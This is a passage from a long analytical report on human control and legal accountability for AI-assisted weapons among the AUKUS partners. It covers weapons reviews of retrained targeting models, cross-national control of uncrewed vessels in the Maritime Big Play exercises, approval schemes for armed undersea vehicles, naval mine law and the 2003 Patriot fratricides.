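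The rocket passed its legal review years ago and worked properly, but American lawyers may never have reviewed the model, because it was not part of a weapon. British lawyers may have reviewed the original version, but probably not the version from the night before. It is unclear whether Australia had adopted the software, since its commander received only a proposal from an ally's drone. If it had, Australia would have needed its own review, because Article 36 requires each country to check a weapon against the rules that bind that country.

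The American engineers know the error rate of the earlier model, which the drone no longer uses. The British unit has tested the retrained model only on pictures from one wood, though it knows that this version finds tanks under tyres. When the commander sees a score of 0.9, nothing on the screen shows that the score may now be less reliable. Perhaps 90 of every 100 marks with that score were correct before the retraining, and perhaps 60 are now.

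The commander answers for approving the strike, because the duty to verify a target doesn't pass to an ally's software. If there was time to send another drone over the farm, failing to do so may have been unlawful. But an honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a crime, so if the commander had good grounds to trust the proposal, perhaps nobody would be punished. The British officer who released the new version of the software made the more important mistake, but never proposed attacking this farm. Australia's policy requires an Accountable Officer at every stage of an AI system's life, but Australia can't appoint one in the British Army.

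This case does not meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because nobody both understood the retrained model and knew that they would answer for this use of it. A short record attached to the model would have helped, and could have stated the version, who last retrained it and with what data, and how it scored in woods, towns and farmland. Under the procedures proposed on The Cove, staff would have flagged the target twice, once because the software belonged to an ally and once because it had recently been updated. The commander would still have needed time to act on those warnings.

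### Faster reviews and limits on changes in the field

The Lieber Institute article argues that the US Army's present system is too slow. One office conducts most reviews, and a substantial change to a weapon in the field invalidates the earlier legal opinion. The article proposes three changes:

- Legal advisers in combat units would carry out the first review, and more senior lawyers would approve the weapon as it matures.
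- Headquarters lawyers would review the basic system, and lawyers in the theatre of operations would review later modifications, with a clearer definition of which ones are substantial.
- A small board would set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, perhaps using AI to screen them.

The delay they want to avoid is dangerous. If a review takes three weeks, the old model will keep missing tanks covered in tyres during that time, and friendly troops may die as a result. A ban on changes would also block corrections that protect civilians, such as a fix made after a unit discovers that the software misidentifies buses as missile launchers.

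Reviews in the field also have drawbacks. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or be able to reach the experts who do. Even those experts can't always explain why a model works. A good test result may then be "more luck than judgement", which a lawyer working overnight near the front would struggle to discover. AI that screens the cases could shorten the queue, but it would also make errors.

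Buchan suggests restricting the system rather than approving it quickly. If the experts cannot satisfy the reviewers that it is predictable and secure, the reviewers may have to limit it to defence, stable surroundings or use under direct human control. A retrained model could similarly keep searching for tanks but send no strike proposals until testers had repeated the old tests. Adding pictures of a known target might then need only those tests, while adding a new kind of target would also need a lawyer's review. Troops would have to rely on the old model for longer, and somebody would have to keep the original test images where all three countries could use them.

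Other proposals concern what happens before and after deployment. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), by researchers in Brisbane, argues that reviews usually come too late in procurement to influence the design, and that lawyers should start during early development. Engineers could then build in test records and version numbers from the start, though this would take more of the lawyers' time. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) has suggested automatic repeat reviews, with a further review whenever new evidence of harm appears. For the deaths at the farm to prompt a further review, someone would have to record them and connect them to the right version of the model.

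Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a more technical solution. They want a registry that ties each AI system to an identified legal person, and machine-readable legal rules that software checks whenever the system acts. Applied to RAAIT, this might suspend a retrained model's authority to propose targets until the responsible person renewed it. They are promoting their own design, and they list empirical validation among the open questions. A drone cut off by jamming couldn't reach a distant registry, so it would need a stored copy of the rules and might not receive notice that its model had been withdrawn.

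## One country's operator, another country's vessel: the Maritime Big Play exercises

The three countries exchanged software in the RAAIT trials. In Maritime Big Play, a series of naval exercises that began in September 2024, they practise controlling one another's uncrewed craft, sometimes from the other side of the world. No official account describes an operator from one country firing a weapon from another country's vessel, but the partners have separately tested most of the steps in such an attack.

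### From mock bombs to live fire

The series began in Portugal, where personnel from the three navies used a command centre to control vessels in Australia. According to the Royal Navy (2024), drones also dropped 3D-printed mock bombs to show how the allies would carry out precision strikes.

The Autonomous Warrior exercise took place a month later at Jervis Bay. Australian and American centres each controlled craft off the other country's coast. The OWL-B, a long-range gliding munition that can circle before it attacks, took part. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II in action at Exercise Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024) gives strike as one purpose of the technology but mentions no attack, real or simulated.

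In July 2025, during the Talisman Sabre exercise, operators at a centre in Australia controlled the Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine Excalibur in UK waters, more than 10,000 miles (16,000 kilometres) away. Excalibur is 12 metres long and was unarmed at the time, according to New Atlas' *Royal Navy robotic sub controlled from 10,000 miles away*. In a separate test, the partners and Japan, which had previously only observed, used sound signals to give a large UUV its task. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *Japan’s participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (2025) places the acoustic tests at Jervis Bay on 16 and 17 July.

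In the exercise that began in late 2025, more than 200 people tested about 30 systems on Australia's east coast. A real munition, an OWL-B, struck "a target at range", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). The department does not say which country's operator launched it, who approved the strike, or whether anyone could have called it off, and it describes no other human decision in the attack. These omissions may be unremarkable, since the target was presumably a practice one.

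In July 2026, Australian and American personnel tested undersea vehicles and an acoustic relay off Hawaii, in scenarios about protecting undersea infrastructure. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) mentions no weapons in its account of the test. Maritime Big Play Pacific followed off Southern California from 5 to 25 October, with more than 40 technologies. According to The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems*, the programme included live fire in scenarios on strikes, undersea warfare and resupply under threat. The US Navy did not name the technologies or give the number of vessels, so it is unclear which craft fired and on whose orders.

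### Steering, setting a task and receiving data

"Control" covered several activities in these exercises. At Jervis Bay in 2024, all three countries analysed data from the cameras and sensors of the Bluebottle, an Australian uncrewed boat. They also shared data from SONIX, a British system that processes messages from submarine-hunting sonobuoys. Receiving such data does not enable a country to direct the craft.

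Strike Net, another British system, went further by letting British operators control remotely piloted American and Australian craft, and American and Australian operators control British ones, according to the Royal Navy (2024). The navy does not specify whether this meant steering by hand or choosing points on a map for the craft's software to follow. In the acoustic test with Japan, people set a task and the vehicle carried it out.

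Someone who only receives or passes on data can still contribute to an attack. In mid-2025 the partners and Japan tested a communications pathway for launching a drone from thousands of kilometres away, and the drone then collected targeting data (Royal Navy, *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead*, 2026). Nobody reported a strike, but in a war another country could have used that data to fire on a target.

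NATO's drone standard, STANAG 4586, defines levels for what a foreign station can do with a drone. At the lowest, the station receives the drone's data second-hand. Higher levels add control of its payload, then of its flight, and finally of launch and landing. The AUKUS governments haven't published a comparable description of who could do what in Maritime Big Play. An armed vessel would need a separate level for permission to fire, because an operator might be competent to steer it but have no authority to attack.

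Accounts of the Excalibur test differ even on whose operators took part. The Royal Navy (2025) describes both a test of the ability to "communicate with" the submerged vessel and "control" of it from Australia. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners make waves acoustic communication testing* (2025) describes Australia transferring "mission control" back to the UK from Jervis Bay, which suggests that an Australian team had control and gave it up.

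But Barton reports in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy* that the operators in Australia were from the Royal Navy. If so, the test showed that a navy can control its own vessel from a great distance, but not that it can take over another navy's vessel. Barton dates the test to August, a month later than the Royal Navy does, so the article may be inexact on other points too. The Royal Navy's later description, "personnel based in Australia", fits either version. The operators' nationality makes little difference to the engineering, but much of the legal case would depend on it if the vessel were armed.

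### A delay of half a second

A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to it and down again. An operator who sends an order through one satellite waits about half a second for the response. Jervis Bay and Plymouth are too far apart for one such satellite to serve both well, and using two would increase the wait to about a second. The signals may have travelled partly by cable, which would be faster.

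At an assumed speed of five knots, Excalibur would move about 2.6 metres in that second, roughly a fifth of its length. The delay that made the TORVICE project's robotic Jeep hard to drive remotely is therefore a minor problem for a slow submarine.

It matters much more what the operator can see. The captain of a crewed submarine can ask the sonar team why they think a sound comes from an enemy vessel and how sure they are. A distant operator may receive only a symbol, a bearing and the software's identification, because the link can't carry everything the sensors record. The operator may also know little about the local ferries and fishing boats. (Communicating with a submerged vessel is harder still.)

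The number of vessels could make this worse. Breaking Defense's *Aussie, US test wide range of naval drone tech, C2* (2024) quotes Madeline Mortelmans, a US defense official, as saying the series lets the partners practise "fielding and maintaining thousands of uncrewed systems". Few of those systems would have a dedicated operator. One person in Australia might supervise craft from three countries and have to remember which restrictions apply to each.

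### Handing over a vessel

When control passes from one centre to another, both crews must always know which of them has it. The receiving crew must first confirm that its link works and that it sees the vessel's true position, settings and orders. The two crews then agree on the moment of transfer, after which the vessel should accept commands only from the receiving crew. They also need a rule for how the first crew takes back control if the receiving crew loses contact.

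A mistake during a transfer of control can wreck the vehicle. In 2006 the pilot of a US border-patrol drone switched control from one console to another in the same control station. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the fuel, and the drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist for the switch. Two navies with different consoles, habits and abbreviations would have more opportunities for this kind of error.

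That is a good argument for common software. The United States wants to combine the best parts of the three national systems into an AUKUS-wide Common Control System, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024). The Royal Navy made a shared approach to such software one of its aims for 2026. But the software would have to enforce national restrictions. If every console can send every order to every vessel, an operator could easily do something the vessel's owner has forbidden.

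On an armed vessel, a handover would have to cover approvals to attack as well as steering. Suppose a British commander approves an attack on a submarine at 10:00, and an Australian officer takes over the vessel at 10:05. The officer hasn't examined the target and may be under stricter orders. The safest rule would be to cancel every approval at handover and make the new crew decide again. That could take several minutes, during which the submarine might escape or attack. But without such a rule, the officer could be controlling an attack that no Australian had considered.

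### Whose rules of engagement apply?

Rules of engagement are a government's orders on when, where and against whom its military may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war but can't permit what it forbids. Members of a coalition often agree on common rules, and each may then add restrictions, called national caveats, on its own forces. In Afghanistan, for example, some NATO members restricted where their troops could operate.

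Coalition headquarters may also have a "red card holder" from each country, an officer who can refuse a mission on behalf of that country's forces. The people carrying out an attack can refuse too. Australian fighter pilots in the 2003 Iraq war reportedly broke off some bombing runs because what they saw did not match their briefing.

In NATO's terms, a government that lends forces to a coalition keeps full command of them but may give a foreign commander operational control, which is the authority to direct them for a particular mission, usually within limits of time and place. A British vessel that an Australian centre directs for 12 hours would therefore still belong to the British forces.

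These arrangements work best when the people and their equipment come from the same country. An Australian jet has an Australian pilot, so one set of caveats covers both. The closest precedent for mixing the two is an officer on exchange. In 2015, British pilots serving with allied units took part in air strikes in Syria before Parliament had approved British strikes there. The defence secretary, Michael Fallon, explained that exchange personnel worked under the host country's chain of command but remained subject to British law.

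An armed version of the Excalibur test is now plausible. On 13 September 2026, Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland, according to Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026). The article does not suggest that anyone in Australia controlled the launch.

Suppose Australia, Britain and the United States are fighting a common enemy. An Australian officer at Jervis Bay controls a British uncrewed submarine that carries an American torpedo. The software identifies a contact as an enemy submarine, and the American admiral who leads the coalition orders an attack. British rules allow the attack if one person agrees with the software, but Australian rules require a second, independent source.

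The Australian officer has to wait for that source. Her authority to use force comes from Australia, and neither the admiral nor the vessel's owner can waive Australian rules. If British rules were stricter, she would have to follow them too, assuming Britain had made them a condition of lending the vessel. So an attack could go ahead only if it met the stricter rule on every point.

The United States has less say once it has supplied the torpedo. It can attach conditions to the supply, such as a ban on certain uses, and the admiral can withdraw the coalition's order. But American rules of engagement don't govern an Australian officer just because the weapon is American. Australia's own crewed submarines already carry Mk 48s, and Australia decides when to fire them.

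A British right to refuse would depend much more on practical arrangements. A British red card holder has a real veto if they can lock the torpedo and see the same sonar data, but may be too late if they have to learn of the attack by phone. The partners could also require a British officer to approve each shot, preferably one with access to another sensor or to someone who knows the vessel's past errors.

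### Which country is responsible?

The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. A country is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations if that conduct is attributable to it. The acts of its armed forces are attributable to it, even when they exceed their orders. A vessel and its software do not count as members of those forces, so attribution depends on the people who directed them.

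Suppose the Australian officer fires without waiting for a second sonar pass, which would have taken three minutes, posed no danger, and shown that the contact was a civilian research submarine. By skipping it, she has probably violated the duty of precaution. The table gives the most likely answers for four ways of organising the same shot.

| Arrangement | Whose rules apply | Who can refuse | Country most likely responsible |
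|---|---|---|---|
| Britain lends the vessel, and an Australian officer under Australian command fires | Australia's, and Britain's conditions for the loan | The officer and her superiors; Britain if it has kept a veto | Australia |
| The same, but a British officer must also approve the shot, and does | Both countries' | Both officers | Australia and Britain |
| Australia places the officer entirely under British command | Britain's, and any Australian caveats | The officer and her British superiors | Britain |
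| A British operator fires from a centre in Australia | Britain's, and Australia's conditions for using the centre | The operator and British superiors; Australia by withdrawing the centre | Britain |

In the second arrangement, neither country can avoid responsibility by blaming the other. The articles allow the injured country to claim against each of them, as long as it does not recover more than its loss. In a related case in 2013, the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three men whom Dutch peacekeepers had made leave their compound at Srebrenica. The peacekeepers had served under the United Nations, but the court accepted that the same conduct can be attributed to both an organisation and a country.

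The third arrangement relies on a rule about forces that one country places at another's disposal. Responsibility moves to the receiving country only if the borrowed people act under its exclusive direction and control. National caveats make this harder to show, because the lending country keeps some say over what its officer does. If Australia keeps giving its officer instructions about the attack, it can't assign the whole responsibility to Britain.

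Supplying equipment is usually not enough to make a country responsible for an attack. Under the articles, the helper must know the circumstances that make the act unlawful, and the act must be unlawful if the helper committed it. Many lawyers think the helper must also intend to assist the unlawful act. Delivering an American torpedo months earlier would almost certainly not meet this test, and neither would Britain's loan of the vessel in the first arrangement. It would be different if British staff watched the sonar data, realised that the officer was about to attack a civilian vessel, and kept the link open for her.

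The Geneva Conventions also oblige countries to "ensure respect" for their rules. Governments disagree on how much this requires them to do about their partners' conduct. On a broad reading, before lending Australia the vessel, Britain should ask how Australia will use it, and Britain should take it back after a serious violation.

Under the law of the sea, a vessel's nationality has some legal consequences regardless of who operates it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes a country responsible for damage to a coastal state if one of its government vessels breaks the rules on passage through that state's waters. Britain could therefore owe compensation for damage caused by a route that an Australian chose. A warship's commander must also be an officer commissioned by the ship's own government, so a British vessel's right to attack would be in doubt if an Australian were in sole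 command. Britain could keep one of its own officers in command, but that officer would need the power to overrule the Australian at the console.

An investigator would first have to find out which of the four arrangements was in force when the torpedo was fired. The console records would be in Australia, the vessel's data in Britain, and the torpedo's software details in the United States, all probably secret. The partners could make this much easier by agreeing beforehand to keep a joint log of every handover, approval and refusal, and to share it with one another after an incident. They could start with unarmed vessels, since such a log would also show who had control of Excalibur in July 2025.

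## Armed undersea vehicles: the shared payload project of 2026

On 30 May 2026, a few months before Excalibur launched its torpedo, the Australian, British and American defence ministers met in Singapore and announced the first "signature project" of AUKUS Pillar II. The project will develop payloads for UUVs, such as sonars and torpedoes. Each country will keep its own vehicles, but a payload from one country should work on the vehicles of all three. The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) lists strike among the uses, along with surveillance, logistics, electronic warfare, and warfare against submarines and surface ships. Deliveries are due to start in 2027.

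In the first phase, each country develops payloads with a different kind of effect, and the partners make them interchangeable. In the second, they develop new payloads jointly. The project also includes shared standards and "common control systems", which presumably means software for operating the vehicles. The fact sheet does not mention human control, the approval of attacks or legal reviews. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Pillar II Signature Project* has essentially the same text, and the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners launch project* does not mention human control either.

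Readers would not expect a short fact sheet to contain rules of engagement, so the omission is weak evidence about the governments' plans. But engineers are now deciding whether a payload can receive an order to cancel an attack, and adding that ability later would be expensive.

Britain will contribute £150 million, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project*. The Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* names three payloads that Britain will lead: a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many echoes into a detailed picture; a submarine-detecting sensor that the vehicle drops off; and a "non-kinetic effector". The ministry says only that the effector will help to "generate underwater effects", but it could be something like a jammer or a decoy. None of the three seems to be an explosive weapon, though an Australian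 or American torpedo might rely on what the British sensors detect.

Defence Technology Review's *AUKUS Pillar II tees off on USVs* (2026) predicts that the weapons will include torpedoes, sea mines and possibly missiles launched underwater, and that buying all of this will take until well into the 2030s.

### Where "under human control" came from

A trade report, Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Launches First Pillar II Signature Project in Undersea Autonomy*, appears to supply the missing assurance. It says the payload requirements include mines and torpedoes "under human control consistent with international humanitarian law", which reads like a condition the three governments have set.

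The phrase more likely comes from *AUKUS goes for uncrewed capability*, an opinion article by Davis and Bassi for The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. They wrote that payloads "could also include weapons", which a UUV would use only under human control, consistent with Australia's legal obligations. The trade report and the article also share a long, nearly identical passage on the project's purpose. That passage in the article could have been copied from the trade report, but the trade report looks like a condensed version of the article, with "could" changed to "requirements" and the reference to Australia left out.

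The public basis for the phrase therefore seems to be two analysts' expectation of how Australia would behave, which is reasonable but doesn't bind anyone. The United States has also denied in Geneva that human control is a legal requirement, so it might consider an attack lawful without the kind of control Davis and Bassi have in mind.

They want people ashore to be able to oversee, manage and "if necessary, directly control" the vehicles, and they call resilient connectivity "a must". Human control therefore depends on a communications link, which is often the first thing a submerged vehicle loses.

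### Ghost Shark, Speartooth and Excalibur

Three vehicles are plausible carriers for the weapons. Ghost Shark is an extra-large UUV that Anduril builds in New South Wales. Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026) reports that Australia is spending A$1.7 billion on a fleet of them, as part of up to A$5.8 billion for uncrewed undersea warfare over ten years. Speartooth, from C2 Robotics, is Australia's other main candidate. EX2's *Royal Navy UK-based XLUUV controlled from Jervis Bay* classes Speartooth as "large", one size below Ghost Shark.

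On 19 October 2026, the Australian government first disclosed that it was fitting payloads to both vehicles and to the uncrewed boat Bluebottle. It gave supply caches, aerial drones and sea mines as examples. It did not say which vehicle would lay the mines or who would authorise laying them.

The British Excalibur, a 19-tonne experimental vessel, is the only one of the three with a publicly reported torpedo launch. Military Times reports that the American Mk 48 torpedo was too long for the payload bay, so engineers hung it under the hull in a cradle. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, says the torpedo was an inert exercise model. Excalibur also had a special system to "fire and control" it, according to Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*.

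The launch showed that the vessel's hardware and software could work with the torpedo. But Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) and Military Times do not report who gave the order to launch, how it reached Excalibur, or how deep the vessel was. Sending the order by radio to a vessel at the surface would be a much easier test of human control than sending it to a vessel at 100 metres.

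The US Navy had approved the work behind the launch in February, according to TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel*, so the launch also did not come from the signature project. The next stage, Project CUTLASS, will use Anduril's Dive-XL, which is closely related to Ghost Shark. The project will cover "command and control architectures" and "tactical employment scenarios", so it should have to address who approves an attack and how.

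A crewed submarine can trail a thin wire behind a Mk 48 torpedo, which lets the crew steer it or call it off after launch. On a UUV, the wire would end at a computer, so a person ashore could use the wire only if the UUV had a working communications link.

### Why a submerged vehicle is hard to reach

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. A radio signal loses about 63 percent of its strength over a distance called the skin depth, which gets shorter as the frequency rises. The skin depth in seawater is one or two centimetres at the frequencies satellites use, and about 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz, in the very low frequency band that navies use to reach submarines. A 20-kilohertz signal has less than half a percent of its strength left ten metres down.

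A sensitive receiver can still pick up very low frequencies at shallow depth, but sending them takes an enormous antenna on land. A UUV could therefore receive a short order this way but not answer it. Davis and Bassi point out that these signals also carry too little data to manage a group of vehicles. As an alternative, they mention lasers, which can reach down to about 70 metres. But a laser needs an aircraft or boat in roughly the right place, and an enemy might notice the craft waiting there.

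Sound travels much farther under water. It moves through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so it takes 20 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, and a question and its answer take at least 40. High-pitched sound carries more data, but the water absorbs it sooner. Echoes from the surface and the seabed also blur the signal, so a link over tens of kilometres carries data very slowly.

Suppose such a link carries 100 bits per second. A report of 200 bits, enough for a type of target, a bearing and a confidence score, takes two seconds to send. A sonar picture of 50 kilobytes takes more than an hour. The person who has to approve an attack could quickly receive the software's classification of the target, but not the evidence for it.

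An enemy with underwater microphones can also hear the vehicle whenever it sends a report, and may be able to locate it. Listening does not reveal the vehicle. It is therefore easier to get a cancellation to a UUV than to get evidence from it, although the sender has to be within range and won't know whether the message arrived unless the vehicle replies.

Crewed submarines have always had these problems. On 7 May 1945 the German submarine U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland, reportedly because it had not received an order to stop attacking that took effect two days earlier. But a crewed submarine has a captain aboard who can decide not to fire, and nobody can do this for a UUV that has lost contact.

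### How far a ship can move

An approval also goes out of date as the target moves. Suppose a satellite photographs an enemy warship, which then sails at up to 15 knots in an unknown direction. After *t* hours, if no land is in the way, the ship can be anywhere within a circle with a radius of 15*t* nautical miles and an area of π(15*t*)² square nautical miles.

After one hour, the area is about 2,400 square kilometres. After six hours, the radius is 90 nautical miles (167 kilometres) and the area is about 87,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Austria. This is 36 times the one-hour area, because the area grows with the square of the delay.

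Intelligence can shrink the area. If analysts are sure the ship will stay within 10 degrees of its course and sail between 13 and 17 knots, the area after six hours is only about 2,600 square kilometres. But if the ship turns while the UUV is out of contact, nobody can send the UUV the new course.

The UUV may have to pick out the warship from many other vessels in such an area, mainly by its sound. Although a commander has formally selected one particular ship, in practice the commander has also trusted the software to recognise that ship and no other.

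### Four ways to approve an attack

Suppose a UUV with a torpedo is watching a busy strait during a war. Its commander could approve an attack in four ways.

In *approval before departure*, the commander selects one warship and the UUV searches for it. This works best against a ship in port, because it stays where it is. Rafidiarimanda mentions that Ukraine has used undersea drones named Sub Sea Baby against the Russian fleet. In December 2025, Ukraine claimed that one had hit a submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, though Russia denied any damage. At sea, much more can change before the attack. The warship may surrender or stop to rescue passengers from a sinking ferry, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire.

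In *approval on surfacing*, the UUV finds a target, comes up, sends its data by satellite and waits for an answer. The commander can look at recent sonar data and perhaps a periscope picture. If the UUV takes 10 minutes to come up, 5 to get an answer and 10 to go back down, a ship at 15 knots covers almost 12 kilometres in those 25 minutes and may get away. Enemy radar might also spot the UUV's mast. Once the UUV dives, the commander probably can't change the decision.

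In *approval by acoustic message*, the UUV stays submerged and reports to a relay, such as an uncrewed boat with a satellite link. The commander can approve or cancel from anywhere as long as the relay works. But a 200-bit report is no more useful to the commander than the map symbol in prompted approval, and sending it may reveal the UUV's position to the enemy. The enemy could also jam the link with noise or imitate the commander's signals, so each order needs a code to prove it is genuine.

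In *approval of a target class in a bounded area*, the commander might permit attacks on any submarine of a certain type inside a marked part of the strait until midnight. The UUV can then remain silent. But the type alone may not show whose submarine it is. China, India and Vietnam, for example, all operate Russian-built Kilo-class submarines. Navies already keep their own submarines out of areas where their forces may attack anything submerged, but neutral navies don't usually announce where their submarines are.

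The UUV could also cross the boundary without detecting it, because GPS does not work under water and the UUV estimates its position from its speed and heading. If the error is 0.5 percent of the distance travelled, the UUV could be a kilometre outside the area after 200 kilometres.

| Test | Before departure | On surfacing | By acoustic message | Target class in an area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of weapon and target | Partly: knows the ship, not what will be near it | Mostly met: recent data, perhaps a picture | Not met: a label and a score | Partly: knows the area, not the later target |
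| Limits on area and duration | Partly: one ship, but a growing search area unless the commander sets limits | Met: one target, for minutes | Met: one target, for minutes | Met if the clock and navigation work |
| Time to decide | Met, but for a forecast | Partly: the target is moving and the UUV is exposed | Partly: enough time, but little to weigh | Met, but for a forecast |
| Power to stop | Not met once submerged | Met until the UUV dives | Partly: works only within range of the relay | Not met |
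| A responsible person | Met if the commander knows the software's errors | Met | Doubtful: the commander could not check the label | Met if the commander knows the software's errors |

For a moving target, only approval on surfacing clearly passes every test before the UUV dives. Navies will dislike it because a UUV's main advantage is staying hidden. A commander could add an acoustic link, so that the UUV tracks a target silently, surfaces once for approval, and then listens for a cancellation during its approach. Once the UUV had fired, a cancellation would not recall the torpedo unless the UUV could relay it.

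How well a given form of approval works also depends on who owns the sensor. Nicolas Groffman, a lawyer at a defence firm, writes for the Lowy Institute that no country will share every undersea data stream, and that some partners may receive only a finished assessment. An Australian commander using a British sensor on an Australian UUV might get the assessment without the recording behind it. Surfacing for approval would then lose much of its value, because the commander couldn't see the evidence even though the satellite link could carry it.

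The two forms that need no link during the mission also depend on nobody tampering with the vehicle. RMIT University's *Australia’s Trade and the Threat of Autonomous Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles* warns that an enemy could capture a UUV and modify it so that it still appears to be Australian. It suggests checking whether the owner can erase the vehicle's data remotely. Remote erasure would protect secrets, but the command would probably have to travel over the same poor links as an order to cease fire.

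### Approval in peacetime

The governments list protecting seabed infrastructure first among the project's uses. Davis and Bassi imagine swarms of uncrewed vessels patrolling Australia's 15 internet cables. Most of this work would happen in peacetime, when a vessel above a cable is much more likely to be a trawler than a ship attempting sabotage.

Allowing a UUV to attack any vessel of a given class near a cable would make little sense there. A country may use force in self-defence, but somebody would have to judge whether an attack was under way, and the cable operator may not know for hours whether an anchor cut the cable by accident. A UUV could instead observe and report, which doesn't require a torpedo.

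Gerald Mako warned in an article published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs that a vehicle could misread signals in contested waters and start an escalation faster than people could respond. The partners might then struggle to establish whether an attack was deliberate or a software error. Mako wants procedures for keeping vehicles apart and a rapid way to communicate after an incident. These measures would help on the surface and ashore, but a submerged UUV might continue its mission while the governments talked.

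### Mines and torpedoes as precedents

Navies have long used weapons that strike without a person approving the target. An anchored mine explodes when a ship touches it or comes close, even if the people who laid it are hundreds of kilometres away. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 drifted for years and killed hundreds of Chinese civilians, according to China's delegation at the 1907 Hague peace conference.

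The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which Britain and the United States ratified in 1909. Its main rules are:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.
- Those who lay anchored contact mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

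The convention covers only contact mines, but many modern mines respond to a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure instead. The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, in which a group of experts restated the law of naval warfare, applies similar rules to mines in general. The manual isn't a treaty, but the duty to warn also exists in customary law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated that law by not warning shipping about mines it had laid off Nicaragua.

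If Ghost Shark lays mines, the important human decision is where to lay them and how long they stay active. Nobody has to approve the destruction of each ship. The UUV could still wait for an operator's confirmation before releasing the mines, which would be much easier than getting confirmation before each explosion because the chosen location won't move.

Homing torpedoes have existed since 1943. After launch, the torpedo steers towards the sound of a ship, and it can follow the wrong one. But the crew has normally detected a target before launch, and the torpedo doesn't run for long. At an assumed 40 knots, it covers 20 kilometres in about 16 minutes. In that time, a ship at 15 knots could reach any point in an area of about 180 square kilometres. After six hours, that area would be roughly 500 times as large.

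The US Navy combined the two weapons in the Mk 60 CAPTOR, an anchored mine that entered service in 1979. It listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected one. Nobody approved the individual target, and in that respect it resembled an armed UUV waiting on the seabed.

### Does a searching vehicle differ?

A navy could argue from these precedents that autonomy at sea is lawful and familiar. Governments have regulated mines and torpedoes for more than a century without requiring a person to approve each target. A UUV might also do less harm than a simple contact mine, which explodes whether a hospital ship or a destroyer hits it. The UUV could compare a ship's sound with a library of warship sounds, stay away from ferry routes, and return home after its mission.

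This is a good argument against treating every autonomous weapon at sea as new, and a commander can indeed keep some control by choosing the place and time. But familiar weapons can still be dangerous, as the drifting mines showed. The older weapons also have limits that a searching UUV lacks. An anchored mine stays in one place, so its users can announce the danger zone and ships can avoid it. A torpedo moves for only minutes, whereas a UUV can move for weeks, and announcing its route would tell the enemy where to look.

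The closest comparison is perhaps the 1907 rule on unanchored mines, which also move without anyone controlling them. The rule allowed these mines to stay dangerous for no more than an hour. That limit may be too strict for a UUV, which can steer and distinguish between ships. Still, the rule suggests that the governments that adopted it did not think a careful decision by the person releasing such a weapon was enough.

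More recent law is less specific. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Who Cut the Cable?* argues that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not clearly account for autonomous systems with varying degrees of human oversight. The ordinary duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to an armed UUV in war, but they don't set a time limit.

US Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines, so how an armed vehicle is classified could also affect whether it needs senior review. The navy might call a Dive-XL a mobile mine if it lies on the seabed and fires a torpedo at any submarine that passes. A Dive-XL that patrols the strait looking for submarines is clearly an autonomous weapon and needs senior review, even though its software and torpedo could be identical. It would make more sense to exempt only weapons that can't leave the place where people put them, and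 to review any vehicle that can.

The AUKUS partners could adapt the old rule by building an expiry time into every weapon payload. The torpedo would lock itself unless the UUV had received renewed permission within, for example, the past six hours. The UUV might have to come close to the surface four times a day to receive that permission, giving an enemy a chance to find it each time. The navies may consider that too dangerous for a UUV that lies in wait for a submarine, but six hours already seems long for one that hunts surface ships among ferries and fishing boats.

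## Do operators catch the machine's mistakes? Patriot in 2003 and later experiments

A commander who receives only a label and a score from a submerged UUV has to judge whether the software is right. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system faced much the same task during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They twice accepted a wrong classification and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. Operators supervised the weapon both times, and later inquiries established a good deal about what they saw and could have checked.

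### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles tracked it, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, the Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

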